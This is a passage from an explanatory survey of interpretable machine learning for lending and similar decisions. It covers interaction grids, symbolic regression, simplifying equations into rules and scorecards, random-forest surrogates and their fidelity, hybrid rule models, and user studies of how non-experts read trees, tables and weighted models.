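A term of this kind is a surface, which software can draw as a grid with one input along each axis and colour showing the contribution. In the example, the grid has four cells. The cell for high credit use and a new job contains +2, and the other three contain 0.

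A reader can no longer interpret a curve by itself. The lender's software could instead show a curve that adds 2 points for high credit use and a grid that subtracts those 2 points for people who have been in their job for at least a year. The predictions would be the same, but someone who looked only at the curve would conclude that high credit use is dangerous for everybody. Unless the software follows a fixed convention for dividing effects between curves and grids, the reader has to add the two together to learn what one input does.

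The number of possible grids also grows quickly with the number of inputs. There are 3 pairs among 3 inputs, 190 among 20, and 1,035 among the 46 in the hospital data. An interaction among three inputs would need a separate grid for every value of the third input, which few people could follow.

### Short equations

An equation can express an interaction much more briefly. Suppose the lender found that this quantity predicts default well:

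r = debt × (1 + late payments) / income

Each late payment counts the full debt once more. Someone who owes half a year's income and has paid late twice has r = 1.5, the same as someone who owes a year and a half's income and has always paid on time. Doubling income halves r. A reader who is comfortable with fractions can work this out from one line, whereas a GAM would need at least one grid to show the same thing.

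Symbolic regression is the usual way to learn such equations. The software searches through many formulas, built from operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms, for one that is both accurate and short, rather than fitting numbers to a formula chosen in advance. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, symbolic regression and EBMs were the best interpretable methods for predicting numerical outcomes, and a direct comparison showed no significant difference between them. The equations did especially well on small datasets but less well on large ones, and more training time didn't help. They stayed very short however much data there was. The paper's explanation is that the selection rule favours short formulas so strongly that it misses finer patterns.

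An equation can be short and still hard to read. The formula log(1 + d²) / (a + √l) has only three inputs, but the effect of each depends on the other two, and the intermediate results don't correspond to anything a borrower or a loan officer would recognise. Most people would have to try out numbers to find out whether another year of account history matters more for someone with heavy debts. A sum of ten terms is longer but far easier to use, because a reader can take the terms one at a time.

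## How is a model simplified until people can read it, and what is lost?

Developers can train a readable model from the start, as with CORELS and RiskSLIM, fit a larger model and then simplify it, or keep a complex model and build a surrogate that imitates it. What is lost depends on which version makes the decisions. If a lender turns an equation into a scorecard and decides with the scorecard, applicants can read the actual rule, and the only loss is in accuracy. If the lender shows the scorecard but still decides with the equation, some applicants will read an explanation that doesn't match their result.

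### Simplifying one equation

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, removed one kind of information at a time from a fitted equation and measured the loss. Their model computes its score as a single product:

z(x) = α · x₁^β₁ · x₂^β₂ · … · xₘ^βₘ

The inputs x₁ to xₘ run from 0.01 to 10.01 after rescaling. Training determines α and the exponents. If α is positive, the risk rises as an input with a positive exponent grows, and falls as an input with a negative exponent grows. Doubling an input with an exponent of 1.4 multiplies the score by 2^1.4, or about 2.6.

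The score then becomes a probability, as in logistic regression. That probability is useful only for ranking cases. A product of positive numbers is positive, so when α is positive, every case has a probability above 50%.

The equation for loan default has 42 inputs, so its product has 42 factors. Hardly anyone could use the equation, even though all of it is visible.

Pruning removes the inputs whose exponents are closest to zero. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, log|z| = log|α| + Σ βⱼ log xⱼ, and removing a set S of inputs changes that sum by at most

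L · Σ |βⱼ| (adding over the inputs in S)

where L is the largest size that log xⱼ can reach, about 4.6 on this scale. The bound is smallest when the removed exponents are smallest, which is the reason for pruning in this order. It is too loose to show how many inputs can go. Lumadjeng and colleagues give an example with three inputs left:

z = c · (credit utilisation)^1.4 · (months employed)^−0.9 · (age)^−0.4

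Removing age could change the log-score by up to 0.4 × 4.6 = 1.8, which would multiply or divide the score by about 6. The pruned equation therefore keeps the smallest number of inputs that performed within 0.01 of the full equation on separate validation data.

The directional rule keeps only the sign of each exponent. In the example, it divides utilisation by months employed and by age, and a reader sees "predict default when utilisation is high, employment is short and age is low".

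For a scorecard, each input becomes a yes-or-no condition, with the cut-point at the median of the training data. The points come from the exponents:

pⱼ = max{1, round(5 · |βⱼ| / largest |β|)}

The exponents 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4 give 5, 3 and 1 points. An applicant with high utilisation and short employment who is not young gets 5 + 3 = 8 points, and the card flags anyone with 6 or more. The tally, the simplest form, counts each condition as one and flags anyone who meets at least two, so it flags this applicant as well. The two forms disagree on only one of the eight combinations. A young applicant with short employment and low utilisation meets two conditions but has only 4 points, so only the tally flags them.

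### What each step cost

Lumadjeng and colleagues tested every form as a standalone classifier. The table gives their results for the loan data, averaged over five random splits.

| Form | Precision-recall area | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Full equation | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Pruned equation | 0.885 | 0.846 |
| Directional rule | 0.642 | 0.568 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.206 |
| Tally | 0.300 | 0.196 |

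Precision is the share of flagged loans that default, and recall is the share of defaulting loans that the model flags. The area under the precision-recall curve combines the two over all thresholds. A random ranking would get about 0.10 here, the share of loans that default. Rank fidelity (Kendall's τ_b) compares the order in which two models place every pair of loans. It is 1 if the models always agree and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Without ties, a value of 0.568 means the models order 78% of pairs the same way.

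Dropping about 35 of the 42 inputs barely worsened the model's predictions. Another method, which sets all but the largest exponents to zero after every training step, kept the same inputs on three of the four datasets and nearly the same ones on the fourth. This suggests that the discarded inputs were not needed for prediction.

The largest losses came from replacing measured values with yes-or-no conditions. Much of this may be due to the median cut-points, which Lumadjeng and colleagues fixed deliberately to isolate the effect of the conversion. These scorecards are therefore not the best the data allow, and a method such as RiskSLIM, which can choose among many thresholds, might do much better.

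A median can fit the task very badly, as it does in their card-fraud data. Only 0.17% of the transactions are fraudulent, and pruning left three inputs. If the three conditions were independent, one transaction in eight would meet all of them. Even if every fraudulent transaction met all three, only about 1.4% of the flagged transactions would be fraudulent. The scorecard's measured area was 0.018, compared with 0.677 for the full equation.

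Keeping more information doesn't always help. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, the tally did better than the scorecard (0.334 against 0.303) and was more faithful to the original ranking. The directional rule matched the full equation (0.381 against 0.380), although its fidelity was only 0.744. Two models can order many cases differently and still be equally good at finding defaulters, so fidelity has to be tested separately from accuracy.

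A simplification can also make a trivial input decisive. One equation for online-shopping fraud had exponents of 0.56 for shared IP addresses, 0.27 for shared devices, 0.01 for a sex indicator and −0.01 for the purchase value. Its score differs by about 7% between the two sexes. The scorecard, however, gives every condition at least one point to keep it visible, and its threshold is 8 points out of 9. Shared addresses and devices together give 7, so the last point must come from the customer's sex or a low purchase value. The tally requires all four conditions, so it never flags anyone whose sex indicator is 0. A lender could see this by reading the tally, but not from the average fidelity or the precision-recall area.

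For the directional rule, a developer can estimate the loss of fidelity before building anything. The formulas are

ρ = βᵀΣd / (√(βᵀΣβ) · √(dᵀΣd)) and τ = (2/π) · arcsin(ρ)

where β holds the exponents, d holds their signs (with 0 for dropped inputs), and Σ describes how the logarithms of the inputs vary together. If the three inputs in the example were uncorrelated and varied equally, ρ would be 0.91 and the predicted fidelity 0.73. With exponents of 1.4, −0.1 and −0.1 instead, the prediction would drop to 0.46, because the rule would treat two nearly irrelevant inputs as equal to the one that matters. On three datasets these predictions were off by 0.017 on average. They failed on the online-shopping data, where the main inputs are small counts that produce many ties, and the average error was 0.236.

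Lumadjeng and colleagues tested the directional rule as a formula that multiplies and divides exact values, but the sentence shown to readers mentions only "high" and "low". Readers can't tell from it what to do when utilisation is high and employment is long. A reader applying it would probably count conditions, which is the tally, and the tally's area on the loan data was less than half the formula's.

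The loan results also don't show how well such equations would work for new applicants. Several of the inputs left after pruning, such as total interest received and time since the last payment, exist only once a loan has been made.

### What readers preferred

Lumadjeng and colleagues showed the four simplified forms for the loan data and the online-shopping data to 36 people, without telling them how well each form performed. Whichever form they saw, people correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of answers. On both datasets, they rated the directional rule, the scorecard and the tally easier to understand than the pruned equation.

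In an analysis of 14 people with a background in finance or risk and 20 researchers in AI or machine learning, preferences for practical use differed by profession. Each person chose once per dataset.

| Preferred form | Finance or risk | AI or machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |
| Pruned equation | 14% | 10% |

Finance professionals mostly passed over the scorecard, which is surprising because their industry already uses it. With 14 people making two choices each, 57% is only 16 choices, so the gap could be quite different in a larger sample. Participants also only said which form they would prefer, and nobody had to make a lending decision with any of them. The researchers who chose points for the loan data didn't know that they were giving up more than 60% of the precision-recall area.

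### How a surrogate copies a complex model

Pruning works on an equation because its parts are visible and developers can remove them one by one. A random forest offers no such starting point. It combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each of which learned from a different random sample of the data. To explain a forest, developers usually build a surrogate. A lender could do this as follows:

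1. Train the forest on past loans and their outcomes.
2. Run the forest on those loans and record its predictions.
3. Train a small tree to reproduce the recorded predictions, without using the real outcomes.
4. Run the forest and the tree on new loans and count how often they agree.

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) calls this procedure "oracle coaching". It needs no access to the forest's trees, so it works for any model that returns predictions. Other methods use the trees directly. One, inTrees, collects the paths through them, removes redundant conditions and arranges the best paths as a rule list. Another picks the tree that differs least, on average, from the others.

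The share of agreement in the last step is the simplest measure of fidelity for yes-or-no predictions. For numerical predictions, developers measure the typical distance between the two models' outputs. Either figure needs a baseline. If the lender's forest refuses 20 of 100 applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody already agrees with it 80% of the time. An average also doesn't show where the errors are. A surrogate with 95% agreement disagrees with the forest on 5 of the 100 applicants, and if the forest refused all five, a quarter of the refused applicants get an explanation that contradicts their result.

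Two models can also agree on predictions while using different information, so Mairhöfer and colleagues compared the variables in each surrogate with those in the forest. They tested 12 methods on 11 kinds of simulated data and 67 real datasets, and mostly report how the methods ranked, not how much better one did than another.

No method was best at everything. For numerical outcomes, SLIM (unrelated to RiskSLIM) usually matched the forest's predictions most closely, and it came first on 23 of 28 real datasets. It grows a small tree and fits a separate additive model at each end point. For categorical outcomes, inTrees had the best average rank. ART, which builds a new tree to resemble those in the forest, produced the most compact surrogates, with only two to five decisions in the simulations. The single most typical tree closely matched the forest in which variables it used, but in one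 simulation it contained 671 decisions and used all the irrelevant variables.

In a simulation where the outcome followed an "exactly one of two" rule, a method called RuleFit reproduced the forest's predictions best while using a rather different set of variables. Its rules would have misled anyone who took them as a description of the forest. In the simulations with categories, an ordinary tree trained on the real outcomes, and not on the forest's predictions, was also among the closest matches to those predictions. Two models can evidently agree just because they learned the same pattern in the data, so high agreement is weak evidence about how the forest works.

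Some methods also failed to run on some datasets. One produced results for only 13 of the 28 numerical datasets, so its ranks are based only on those 13.

### Should anyone rely on a surrogate?

Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop both CORELS and RiskSLIM, argues that nobody should use a surrogate to explain a model that makes high-stakes decisions. If the surrogate matched the original model everywhere, the organisation could use the surrogate instead. Otherwise, the surrogate misdescribes some decisions, and the people affected can't tell whether theirs is among them. She recommends training a readable model from the start. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also argues that explanations added after training are approximations, while a readable model's explanation is exact.

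Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* that a reason explains something if it is relevant to the question and lets the person who asked act in a more informed way. The reason has to approximate the truth but need not be true. Newton's mechanics still explains a great deal although relativity has replaced it, and physicists learned from a series of atomic models that turned out to be wrong. Gods do not count as an explanation of thunder because they are too far from the truth. On this view, a surrogate that agrees with a forest 95% of the time can be a good explanation, as long as readers know that figure.

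Physicists know where Newton's laws fail, such as near the speed of light, and can avoid using them there. A surrogate, by contrast, usually comes with one average, and an applicant can't tell from it whether the surrogate is reliable for people like her. Besold and Uckelman leave open how much truth an explanation needs, and they acknowledge that a simplified account may cause problems where legal liability is at stake.

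Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for individual decisions. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs the real reason for it. A lender can check whether the surrogate and the forest agree on her case before showing her an explanation, but as the RuleFit example shows, the surrogate may have reached the same answer from other variables. An approximation is more useful to an auditor. An auditor who suspects from a surrogate that a forest treats people with new accounts harshly can test this on the forest itself, so an error in the surrogate wastes only some time.

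### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin's alternative is attractive only if readable models predict well enough. In 2018 Besold and Uckelman thought that more interpretable approaches generally performed worse than deep learning, often much worse. They were comparing performance on tasks where deep networks excel, whereas lenders and hospitals often work with tables of measurements.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 readable methods on 216 tabular datasets, which provides broad evidence of how much difference the choice of readable form makes. Because it compared these methods only with one another, it doesn't show how much accuracy a lender would give up by replacing a forest with a readable model.

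In the benchmark, the choice of method made little difference for yes-or-no outcomes. Explainable boosting machines, which add up one curve per input, had a slight lead, and a simple probabilistic method called naive Bayes did worst. The other methods performed too similarly to rank reliably. A dataset's size, balance and other characteristics did not predict which method would do best. A lender would have to try several methods, but has little reason to assume that the smallest model will be the worst.

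The choice of method mattered more for numerical outcomes. Plain linear models did worst, especially where the true relationship was curved. When a single input was strongly related to the outcome, all methods did about equally well. A stricter test withheld a quarter of the range of outcomes during training and then measured predictions in that quarter. Boosting machines and symbolic regression still did best, while decision trees and equations with squares and products did relatively worse than before.

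A readable form loses the most accuracy when its shape doesn't suit the data, as when a straight line is used for a curved relationship or a split at the median for a rare event. The benchmark also cites a comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. That comparison covers only one family of models, and it is still sensible to train a complex model as well, if only to measure how much accuracy the readable one loses.

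### Do readers notice when fidelity is low?

An imperfect surrogate would do less harm if readers could tell that it was unreliable. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how 200 people coped with explanations of varying correctness in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* The explanations were coloured highlights on curves rather than rules or surrogate models, so the results apply here only by analogy.

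Each curve wandered at random and contained one short peak or valley, which determined whether a simulated AI put the curve in class A or class B. The random parts had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the highlight to know where to look. The highlight covered exactly the right stretch for one group, and Baer and colleagues shifted it for the others so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback.

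People predicted 69% of the answers with fully correct highlights, 62% at 85% correctness, 54% at 70% and 53% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. It is unclear from the experiment whether the fall from 69% to 62% was real. The fall to 54% was real, but the further fall to 53% was not meaningful, perhaps because people were already close to guessing at 70% correctness.

People's confidence fell much less than their performance. In the group with fully correct highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell to 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group, although only 4 of 50 and 2 of 48 people in those groups could name the pattern. Within the groups with incorrect highlights, people's ratings of their own understanding were almost unrelated to how well they predicted the AI. Participants saw the AI's real answer after each of 20 practice cases. Loan applicants do not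 get this feedback, so someone who receives a single explanation for a refusal has even less chance of noticing that it is wrong.

Correct explanations did not ensure understanding either. Many people in the 100% group still predicted at close to chance, and of the 23 who predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, only 12 could describe the pattern. A lender therefore can't treat readers' satisfaction as evidence that a simplification is faithful, and has to measure fidelity directly.

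### Readable rules for only some people

A hybrid model avoids imitation by using readable rules where they work well and a complex model everywhere else. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, give an example that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend:

1. If the defendant has no prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no.
2. Otherwise, if there are more than five priors and the defendant is 24 to 30, predict yes.
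3. Otherwise, if there are one to three priors and the defendant is at least 30, predict no.
4. Otherwise, ask a random forest.

Each rule is the real reason for the decisions it makes, so fidelity isn't a problem. But the list leaves many people without a rule. The forest makes the prediction for every defendant under 24, whatever their record. Defendants aged 24 to 29 get a readable decision only if they have more than five priors, and they are then always predicted to reoffend.

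Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure this by finding the share of people the rules cover in each group and subtracting the lowest share from the highest. If the rules covered 70% of older defendants and 20% of younger ones, the gap would be 0.5. They trained thousands of hybrid models with four methods on data about reoffending, income and employment, and compared groups by age, gender and race. Gaps were common, and several were close to 1, meaning the rules covered nearly everyone in one group and nearly nobody in another. With one method, African-American defendants were generally less likely than others to get a readable decision. The gaps were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of all cases, where a hybrid model makes substantial use of both parts.

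Chance also plays a role for individuals. Among models with nearly the same accuracy, some cover a given person with a rule and others send the same person to the forest. If f is the share of such models that cover her, the measure of arbitrariness is

1 − 2 · |f − ½|

It is 0 if all the models treat her the same way and 1 if they split evenly. At 90% coverage it is 0.2. Arbitrariness was also highest when both parts of the model handled many cases.

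Developers can reduce the gaps between groups by limiting them during training. Jabbar Zare and colleagues changed two of the training methods to reject any rule list with a gap above 0.05. The gaps also shrank on new data, accuracy changed little, and the lists grew only slightly longer, but the arbitrariness for individuals stayed about the same. The limit applies only to how often each group gets a rule, not to what the rule predicts. A hybrid model could cover young and old defendants equally often and still give the older ones readable reasons for release and the younger ones readable reasons for detention.

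## Which forms do non-experts read correctly?

The lender's table, tree and rule give the same eight decisions, so a perfect reader would do equally well with all of them. Since at least 2011, researchers have measured how well real readers do. In most experiments, people see a model and a case, then work out the model's output, check a claim about the model, or deal with a change to the case. The researchers record how often people are right and how long they take, and sometimes ask how confident they feel or how hard they found the question.

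### Tables and trees

In an early comparison, *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) tested business students who had never used decision tables, trees or rules. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They used both ordinary rules, which test one input at a time, and oblique rules, which test a weighted combination, such as "twice the debt minus the income is more than 5". The students were most accurate, fastest and most confident with the tables, and they also preferred them.

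Exactly one row of a table fits each case, as in the lender's eight-row example, so readers can stop looking once they find it. This probably explains part of the advantage of tables. They lose that advantage as models grow, because they soon become too long to search.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, studied only classification trees and varied their shape. The trees had 3 to 11 end points and sorted animals into classes such as mammals, birds and fish. Of the 69 participants, 52 answered all 98 questions. They were data-mining experts, other IT specialists, and informatics students who had taken at least an introductory course, so even the students were not complete beginners.

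| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Check a statement against the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Say what must change for the animal to fall into another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Find an unusual property within a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

Almost everyone could follow a path through the tree. On the last task, which requires comparing several parts of the tree, the experts got 89% right and the students 64%.

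In the classification task, having to go further down the tree for an answer slowed people down significantly in 13 of 18 comparisons and made the question feel harder in 16, but it didn't make them less accurate. The rest of the tree mattered little if the answer was near the top. When people rated whole trees, however, their ratings correlated more strongly with the number of end points (0.97) than with the depth of the tree (0.57). These figures come from only 11 trees, none of which people found difficult on average.

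Piltaver and colleagues also propose two measures that take account of how far down each end point is. The simpler one is

c₁ = Σ wₗ · dₗ

where dₗ is the number of questions on the path to end point l, and wₗ is a weight that the developer chooses. If the weight is the share of cases that reach the end point, c₁ is the average number of questions per case. The paths in the lender's tree have 1, 2, 3 and 3 questions. If 20% of applicants have a late payment and 60% have neither a late payment nor high credit use, the average is 0.2 · 1 + 0.6 · 2 + 0.2 · 3 = 2.0. The second measure adds up the number of branches at each question instead. With equal weights, the two measures had correlations of 0.74 and 0.90 with people's ratings, so simply counting the end points worked better than either. That count is a sensible limit for an auditor who has to read the whole tree, but the average number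 of questions is more relevant to a clerk.

Checking a negated statement was also slower and harder than checking a positive one, and negation had a larger effect than extra depth, end points or branches. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated a drawn tree 2.3 points more comprehensible than the same tree in plain text. Meaningful names for inputs and classes raised the rating by 1.5 points compared with meaningless ones.

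### Long rules and new words

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, asked which kinds of complexity slow down readers of rule sets. They chose rule sets partly because an earlier experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec found that people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from rule sets than from rule lists. In six online experiments, the rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants chose a food or drug that fitted the rules, checked a recommendation, or said whether replacing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was correct.

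Each extra rule added about 1 second to the time people needed, each extra term in a rule's output added about 2 seconds, and a new concept added about 6 seconds. Repeating a condition in several rules had no significant effect, although developers of rule sets have worked to avoid such overlap.

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that can recur in the rules. For example, the lender could call applicants "stretched" if they have high credit use and under a year in the job, and then flag anyone who is stretched or has a late payment. Lage and colleagues found that people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had a name and a separate definition than when the rules spelled out the conditions each time. They had expected the opposite, and two of them, Doshi-Velez and Kim, had previously suggested defining new concepts. A clerk who uses "stretched" every day might still save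 time, because the words in the experiments changed from question to question and participants couldn't get used to a concept.

None of these kinds of complexity clearly reduced accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy before speed. Difficulty ratings mostly rose with response times. People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer the question about a replaced fact than to choose a recommendation, and they got that question wrong more often.

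These results describe people who were already good at this kind of task. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and kept 367, excluding most of the others for failing the practice questions. Some of those excluded might have learned the task with more training, but an applicant who gets a rule set in a letter won't receive any training.

### Counting the reader's steps

We can't compare a tree with a weighted sum by counting rules or end points. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) uses a measure that works for both, the number of operations a computer performs to turn a given input into the output. At each question in a tree, this measure counts one operation for fetching a value, one for checking whether the path has ended, and one for choosing a branch. A path with 5 questions takes 17 operations and one with 10 takes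 32, which fits the formula 3d + 2 for d questions. A weighted sum takes the same number of operations for everyone, but by this formula the lender's tree takes 5 for someone with a late payment and 11 for the applicant with high credit use and a new job.

The experiment had 1,000 participants, and the analysis covers the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The data were artificial, and the inputs were labeled only with letters. For the regression and the network, participants followed a worksheet to do the arithmetic. They first worked out the output for one case. They then gave the output for the same case with one input slightly changed, this time without blanks for a new calculation.

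| Model | First output correct | Output after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns and 25% in the last. People scored 54% on the network, which was not clearly better than guessing, so even those who had just computed its output by hand couldn't tell what a small change would do.

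People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. Only trees showed a clear drop in accuracy. The regressions and the networks didn't overlap in their number of operations, so the experiment can't show whether networks are hard because of the number of operations or for some other reason. Counting operations also treats a comparison and a multiplication by −0.26 as equal work, which is true for a computer but not for most people.

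Layout also affects how quickly people read rules, even when the logic stays the same. In a 2021 crowdsourced experiment, 338 people read classification rules in several designs. They worked fastest when the design aligned the same inputs across rules and showed conditions graphically, and they were no less accurate or confident. Rules aligned this way resemble a decision table, so layout may explain some of the advantage tables had in 2011.

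### Rules or weights

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, studied how people reason with decision trees ("rules") and linear models ("weights"). They trained one small neural network to predict wine quality and another to predict whether a mushroom is edible, each from six inputs. Participants read a surrogate of the network, either a tree or a linear model. The labels were "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms.

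In the first part, 24 students thought aloud as they worked. To predict the output from weights, some multiplied the larger weights by the inputs and roughly added the results. Others ignored the size of the weights and looked at whether each weight was positive or negative and whether a bar showed a high or a low value. With rules, students followed the path from the top.

Students used four strategies to change the output. With weights, one student calculated that a mushroom's total of 290 had to fall below zero. Height had a weight of 90, so he divided 290 by 90, got a little over 3, and reduced the height by 4. Others picked an input that seemed powerful and adjusted it until the change felt large enough. With rules, students moved an input across a threshold, usually at the first or last question on the path. With both weights and rules, some students repeated a change they had made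 for an earlier case.

The second part had 340 online participants, after another 300 were excluded for failing screening questions. One group got rules, one got weights, and one got a random mix. Each person predicted the network's output for 40 cases and then tried to change it for 40 more, which gave about 27,000 answers in total. They could see the explanation on the screen for some cases and had to rely on memory for the rest. After each prediction they saw the network's real output, but they got no feedback on their changes.

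Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose the cases so that the surrogates agreed with the network 90% of the time, which means someone who applied a surrogate perfectly would predict 90% of the network's outputs. On the mushroom data, people who could see the explanation predicted 78.7% of the outputs with rules and 65.6% with weights. On the wine data, weights did better, but the difference was clear only when people worked from memory. In those cases, they predicted 72.3% with weights and 63.9% with rules.

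The shape of the data explains part of this. In the wine data, the inputs have roughly linear effects, so a reader can learn that more alcohol points to Type 2 and more vinegar taint to Type 1. The mushroom data are less linear. For example, if medium-width mushrooms were one type and narrow and wide ones were the other, two thresholds could express this but a single weight for width could not. The mushroom tree also had two fewer end points than the wine tree, so its readers had a slightly easier task.

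### Why rules are harder to remember

Removing the rules from the screen reduced accuracy from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. Removing the weights made no significant difference.

To follow a tree from memory, a reader has to remember the first input, its threshold, where each branch leads, and then the next input and threshold. An input can also appear twice with different thresholds, as alcohol did in the wine tree. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72. If a reader remembers each input and each threshold correctly nine times out of ten, the chance of getting through three questions without a mistake is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, though a wrong path sometimes leads to the right answer. Someone who uses weights can forget most of the numbers and still do well if they remember which inputs raise the prediction and which lower it.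 Feedback also helps them correct their impressions.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a model of the reader, called CoXAM, to test such explanations. It stores each weight, input and threshold as a separate memory with an activation of

A = ln(Σ Δtⱼ^(−0.5)) − m + noise

where Δtⱼ is the time since the memory's j-th use and m is the number of details that don't match what the reader is trying to recall. The reader remembers an item only if its activation is above a personal threshold. Without noise or mismatches, a weight last used 4, 16 and 100 seconds ago has an activation of ln(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.1) = −0.2. A tree threshold used once, 100 seconds ago, has −2.3. A reader whose personal threshold is −1 will remember the first and forget the second.

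CoXAM then converts what the reader remembers into evidence for an answer. With weights, the evidence is the absolute value of the total contribution divided by the sum of the absolute values of the individual contributions. Contributions of 5, 3 and −1 give 7/9, or 0.78, and lead to a quick and fairly reliable answer, while 5, −4 and −2 give 1/11, or 0.09, and lead to an answer close to a guess.

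Finally, CoXAM chooses the strategy with the highest value of

V = U − γ · T

where U is the chance of success, T is the expected time in seconds, and γ is the cost of a second to this reader. In the simulations for wine, judging by the direction of the weights gave 75.5% correct answers in 11.2 seconds, and following the tree gave 72.1% in 8.7 seconds. If a second costs 0.02, the values are 0.53 and 0.55, so the reader takes the faster and slightly less accurate route. For readers who had seen both forms, CoXAM did mostly choose the tree.

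CoXAM was fitted to each person's predictions and then reproduced the average accuracy of those same predictions, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points across the 12 combinations of data, form and visibility. It wasn't tested on new readers. The times are simulated, based on assumptions such as one second to read an item and two for a calculation. CoXAM's estimates of how often people used each strategy are inferences, since the online participants didn't explain their reasoning.

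### Why it is harder to change an output than to predict it

On the wine data, people succeeded in changing the network's output in 43.6% of cases with weights and 26.8% with rules. On the mushroom data, the forms didn't differ significantly. These percentages are low, though they can't be compared directly with those for predictions, where guessing gives 50%.

A reader can predict an output by following one path or estimating one sum, but changing the output also requires choosing which input to change and by how much. Many people seem to have avoided making these choices. CoXAM attributes about 43% of the changes in the rules group to repeating an earlier change, which was the least successful strategy.

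The surrogate caused many of the failures. In the simulations with the wine tree on the screen, moving an input across a threshold changed the tree's output 61% of the time but the network's output only 33% of the time. A surrogate can agree with a network on 90% of cases and still put the boundary between the two types in a slightly different place. The instructions asked for the smallest change that would work, which led careful readers to stop just past the tree's threshold, sometimes short of the network's boundary. Larger changes succeeded more often in the simulations because they were more likely to cross both.

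The lender's applicants could have the same problem. If a surrogate for a complex model shows a cut-off of 80% for credit use, an applicant who lowers hers to 79% has read the explanation correctly. She may still be refused, because the surrogate only approximates the model.

### Why the experiments disagree

Trees clearly worked better than weighted sums in the experiment by Slack and colleagues, but weights worked at least as well as trees for the wine data. One reason is that Slack and colleagues' participants had to multiply decimals on a worksheet, where one slip could change the answer, while readers in the wine task could do well by judging direction alone. The wine readers also had 40 cases with feedback to learn from, whereas the worksheet participants saw each type of model only once, with inputs called a, b and c.

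Studies also differ in the "what if" questions they ask. Lage et al. and Slack et al. gave people a change to the input and asked how it would affect the model's output. Bin Rawshan et al. asked people to find a change that would alter the output, which is what a refused applicant needs to do. Success at predicting the effect of a given change is weak evidence that people can find one themselves.

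The effect of size depends on the range tested and on what researchers measure. In the 2026 experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between trees with two and three levels, or between models with three and six weights, but all of these are small. Slack and colleagues put no limit on the depth of their trees, and accuracy fell as the paths got longer. In the studies by Piltaver and colleagues and by Lage and colleagues, size mostly affected how long people took. A clerk with a queue of applicants might not take that extra time and could make more mistakes.

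Who the readers are matters at least as much. Piltaver and colleagues' participants had technical backgrounds and classified animals almost perfectly. Two of the online studies excluded about half of their recruits or more for failing test questions. The third required only that recruits do simple addition and make an honest effort, and nearly a quarter of their answers about trees were wrong. The error rate among ordinary applicants is probably closer to that last figure, or higher.

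Only the 2026 experiment took the explanation away from participants. Its results favour a tree or table for a clerk who can keep it on the desk, at least when the model is small. It is less clear what to give an applicant who reads a letter once, because weights were easier to remember, but only after dozens of cases with feedback. None of these experiments tested scorecards or GAM curves. The closest evidence for scorecards is the survey by Lumadjeng and colleagues, where respondents didn't have to work out a total.

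## How can an interface show the whole model first and the detail on request?

Unlike a printed table, a screen can start with a summary of the model and let readers open only the parts they want. Designers call this progressive disclosure. If a model had sixty rules, a loan officer could check one without reading the rest, and an auditor could open them all.

The best-known guideline comes from Shneiderman (1996), in *The Eyes Have It*: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". He had rediscovered it in ten projects, but called it only a starting point. He had collections in mind, such as films or computer files. An overview displays the whole collection, filters remove the items a user doesn't care about, and a click on one item opens its details.

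An overview of a model shows all its rules, curves or branches and how many cases each one affects. A filter hides the minor ones or limits the display to one group of cases. On request, the interface shows details, including exact thresholds and the data behind them. Filtering is riskier here than in a film database because a hidden rule still decides cases, and anyone who reads the list without it will get those cases wrong.

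### From a classifier to a matrix of rules

*RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) presents an interface for people such as doctors and financial analysts, who may have to work with a classifier but know little about machine learning. The software extracts a rule list as a surrogate for the classifier. It estimates how the inputs are distributed in the training data, then generates artificial cases from that estimate to train the list. These cases help when real data are scarce, and they include combinations of inputs that the real data lack.

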